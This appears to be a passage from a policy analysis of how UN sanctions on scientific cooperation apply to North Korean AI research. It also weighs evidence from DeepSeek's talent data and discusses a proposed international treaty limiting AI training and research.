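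The 2017 paper by North Korean, Chinese and American-based authors, which may have been finished before the suspension, is harder to classify. The authors used a neural network to control the speed of an electric motor without a sensor. They intended the motor for the joints of industrial robots, and 38 North noted that it might also suit computer-controlled machine tools. The work arguably falls under advanced manufacturing techniques, a reserved field.

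A paper from June 2019 would probably have stayed on the easier track, where paragraph 11 leaves the decision to "the State engaging in" the cooperation. A scholar at George Mason University's campus in South Korea and two at Pyongyang University of Science and Technology used machine learning to improve software that reads printed Chinese. They published the paper two and a half years after the suspension began, so it is hard to argue that they had finished the work before then. An official could reasonably have found the project harmless, although the same software could help an engineer digitize Chinese technical manuals. It is less clear which government should have reviewed it, because the campus is in South Korea but the university is American. Kim mentions no clearance from either.

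Paragraph 11's test concerns only nuclear activities and ballistic missiles, so joint research on other military uses of AI, such as artillery tactics, could pass it. In 2022 a North Korean journal published a study of reinforcement learning for wargames. The program earned rewards for winning the battle, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. Kim inferred that the researchers had in mind small battles with artillery. Other measures should still prohibit a joint study of this kind. The technical-assistance ban covers help with the use of arms, and 38 North pointed out that resolution 2270 also bars transfers that could improve the North Korean military's operational capabilities.

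Kim wrote that the wargame researchers had collaborated with Chinese scholars, but the evidence is weak. The journal gave few details about the lead author, Ri Jong Hyok. A publication database lists a Ri Jonghyok at Kim Il Sung University who wrote several papers with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020, one of them linked to China Unicom, a telecoms company under American financial restrictions. The two may be the same person, but the match is based mainly on the name and the field. The wargame paper also cites a Chinese study of simulated air combat by a scholar with military ties, but citing a published paper is not cooperation.

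The Ri in the database published a paper in 2023 on transfer learning, which means retraining an existing model for a new task. Kim worries that North Koreans could take a foreign model that recognizes objects from the air and retrain it on military targets. A researcher who has mastered this technique needs to be able to download models more than to work with foreign colleagues.

### How much joint AI research there is

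North Korea set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many of its universities have added AI programs since 2018. In a flyer, one North Korean company, Yalu River Technology Development, advertises surveillance cameras that use neural networks and claims to work with technology firms from more than 20 countries. The flyer is poor evidence that those partners exist. If they do, and if the company is officially sponsored, the suspension of scientific cooperation applies to their joint technical work.

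Kim's later search, published in August 2024, gives a better idea of the scale. He found 161 papers for 2017 to 2023, of which roughly 70, or about ten a year, had Chinese co-authors. Many of the papers with co-authors from other countries were not really about AI or involved little joint work, such as a review summarizing an event that North Koreans had attended. In all, 45 foreign universities and institutes published papers with North Korean ones. North Korea ranked 145th in the world by number of papers, about level with Togo, while China published some 860,000.

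These numbers show that there was not much joint AI research before the suspension and that some continued after it, although a country can be better at AI than its publications suggest. 38 North reported no indication that the collaborations involved direct military applications. Some of the Chinese universities are on the US Entity List because of their links with China's armed forces, which is a reason to look at their North Korean projects first.

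### The Russian exchanges of October 2026

Russia's education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, met his North Korean counterpart, Ri Yong-chol, in Pyongyang on 19 October 2026. *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the two agreed to expand exchanges in AI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing Kravtsov's ministry, reported only that they discussed sharing experience in AI and in the upbringing of children, and confirmed that they wanted to keep cooperating on education. Yonhap noted that North Korean state media gave no details of the talks. The only document that state media described as signed was a supplementary agreement on a Russian education center, which a Pyongyang teacher-training university will run with a Russian one.

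So there may be no written AI agreement with commitments. Kravtsov's ministry is responsible for schools, while a separate ministry handles universities and science. Two weeks earlier, Kravtsov had announced that his ministry would create a neural network for education, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The most likely subject is therefore AI in classrooms.

Two ministers who exchange information about school software are hardly engaged in scientific cooperation. If Russia goes on to develop such software with North Korean officials, the suspension will apply. None of these accounts mentions a notice to the sanctions committee, so it is unclear whether Russia has sent one.

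A plan in Novosibirsk is more specific and raises more serious questions. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Kim Il Sung University is to open its first office in Russia at Novosibirsk State University by the end of 2026. Student exchanges and placements for young North Korean scientists are to follow in 2027, at the university and at nearby institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The main fields are chemistry, physics, mathematics, information technology and new materials. *Вуз из КНДР откроет свой офис в Новосибирске до конца 2026 года* (Новосибирские новости, 2026) lists the same fields for joint projects.

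Research placements are training, so the teaching ban also applies to them. Russia would need an exemption from the committee for placements in advanced physics or advanced materials science. It could also need one for a placement in AI, which might count as one of the "related computer sciences". The office also plans Korean lessons by visiting North Korean teachers, which are lawful.

The number of ordinary North Korean students in Russia is still small. In 2025, 96 enrolled at Russian universities, according to asiae.co.kr's *Closer North Korea-Russia Ties Amid Ukraine War*, mainly at Far Eastern Federal University, Peoples' Friendship University and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, which trains diplomats. These choices do not suggest a large program in AI, though the figures do not include fields of study.

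### Would a wider ban slow an AI program?

Suppose the Council, or a group of states, banned all expert help to a country's AI developers, including help unrelated to weapons. The ban would work only if those developers depended on foreign experts. The long argument over centrifuges is also about whether the engineers needed foreign experts, but AI researchers publish far more of their methods and code than centrifuge engineers did.

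The most detailed evidence concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model startled American competitors in January 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of the people behind the company's first five papers. Those papers had 223 authors. Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of them in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, and known affiliations for 201.

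| DeepSeek authors with known affiliations | Number | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions throughout their careers | 111 | 55% |
| Affiliated with an American institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| Affiliated with a Chinese institution in 2025 | 171 | 85% |
| Affiliated with an American institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 with American ties, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. The Hoover Institution repeated the analysis in June 2026, by which time DeepSeek had published seven main papers with 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, nearly the same share as before.

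Foreign experience may still have mattered more than these totals suggest. The authors with American ties had a median of 565 citations, against 249 for the whole group. But universities abroad tend to invite people who are already good, so the gap does not show that time abroad made them better. Among the 31 people who worked on all five early papers, 28 had known affiliations, and half of those had spent time outside China, compared with 45% of the whole group. If foreign training had been essential, the difference between the core team and everyone else would probably be bigger.

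The data are less reliable than the precise percentages suggest. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found that OpenAlex has trouble separating scholars who share a name. Under one common Chinese name, they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. The DeepSeek results show signs of the same problem, because they place authors at a Boston children's hospital, a fuel-cell company and a Florida health provider. Such errors add foreign affiliations that an author never had, so the true share of home-trained researchers could be higher than 55%. It could also be lower, because someone who took a degree abroad without publishing there could look entirely home-trained.

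Even allowing generously for both errors, DeepSeek is strong evidence that a country with large, good universities can build a leading AI company mostly with people it trained itself. A ban on expert help would have come far too late to stop it. DeepSeek is weaker evidence about North Korea, which has nothing like China's universities. A visiting engineer who has run large training jobs could save a North Korean team months of failed attempts, so a ban on such visits would probably delay any effort to train a big model from scratch. The ban would do much less to stop the team from adapting a model that a Chinese or American company had already published, which is cheaper for most weapons work.

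### Limits on research itself

If AI knowledge spreads mainly through published research, a ban on contact between people would not stop most of that spread. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, has proposed going much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's draft treaty, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent some AI research.

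The draft would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. The coalition would also track AI chips and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites.

The research ban exists because limits on computing become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a lawful run of 10²⁴ operations could match what had once taken 9 × 10²⁴. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress by itself. A wholly different approach to AI might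 need so few chips that inspectors could no longer learn much by counting them.

The treaty would therefore forbid research that advances toward superintelligence or that makes the treaty harder to verify. States would check by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. The draft's sponsors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

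The UN bans can keep North Koreans out of a course but cannot stop them from reading a paper. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would address this weakness by preventing the paper from being written. Its restrictions would apply to every AI researcher in the member countries, not only to the nationals of two states. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they propose starting with transparency measures and building up from there.

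They also concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they expect negligible damage outside AI. That seems optimistic, because biologists and climate scientists train models too, and a more efficient way to train a protein model may work just as well for a general one. The draft makes exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars, which helps people who use existing methods but not those who need new ones. Whether the loss of academic freedom is worth it depends almost entirely on the danger. Even a 10% chance of extinction, the figure the draft uses, is good reason to accept a large loss, but not for someone who finds that figure baseless.

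For North Korea, 38 North recommended a far lighter approach, in which governments would work with the hosts of international conferences to make scholars aware of the risks of collaboration while safeguarding academic freedom. This would reach researchers who give informal advice without knowing who is asking, but it would not stop those who know and help anyway.

Discrimination is a smaller problem for the treaty than for the UN bans, because the treaty limits research by subject rather than by nationality. Its enforcement could still discriminate, since visa bans are one way to put pressure on states that stay out. A narrower AI ban based on nationality would face the objection that the Dutch Supreme Court upheld in the case of Iranian students. It would also be imprecise. The 49 DeepSeek authors with American ties had passed through 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution had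 hosted more than three of them. To keep them out, the United States would have had to turn away a great many Chinese students who had no connection to DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston concluded from their figures that the United States should instead work harder to attract and keep such people.

Vagueness is the hardest objection to answer. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, and an official who read it that year would have had little reason to see it as a step toward superintelligence. The list of approved methods avoids this problem for monitored training runs by forbidding any method that hasn't been approved, much as paragraph 11 does. But the research ban would also apply to work on paper and to small experiments that need no approval. Scientists and their universities' lawyers would have to guess which of this work was banned, and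 the lawyers might be as cautious as Norwegian administrators became after the microscope case.
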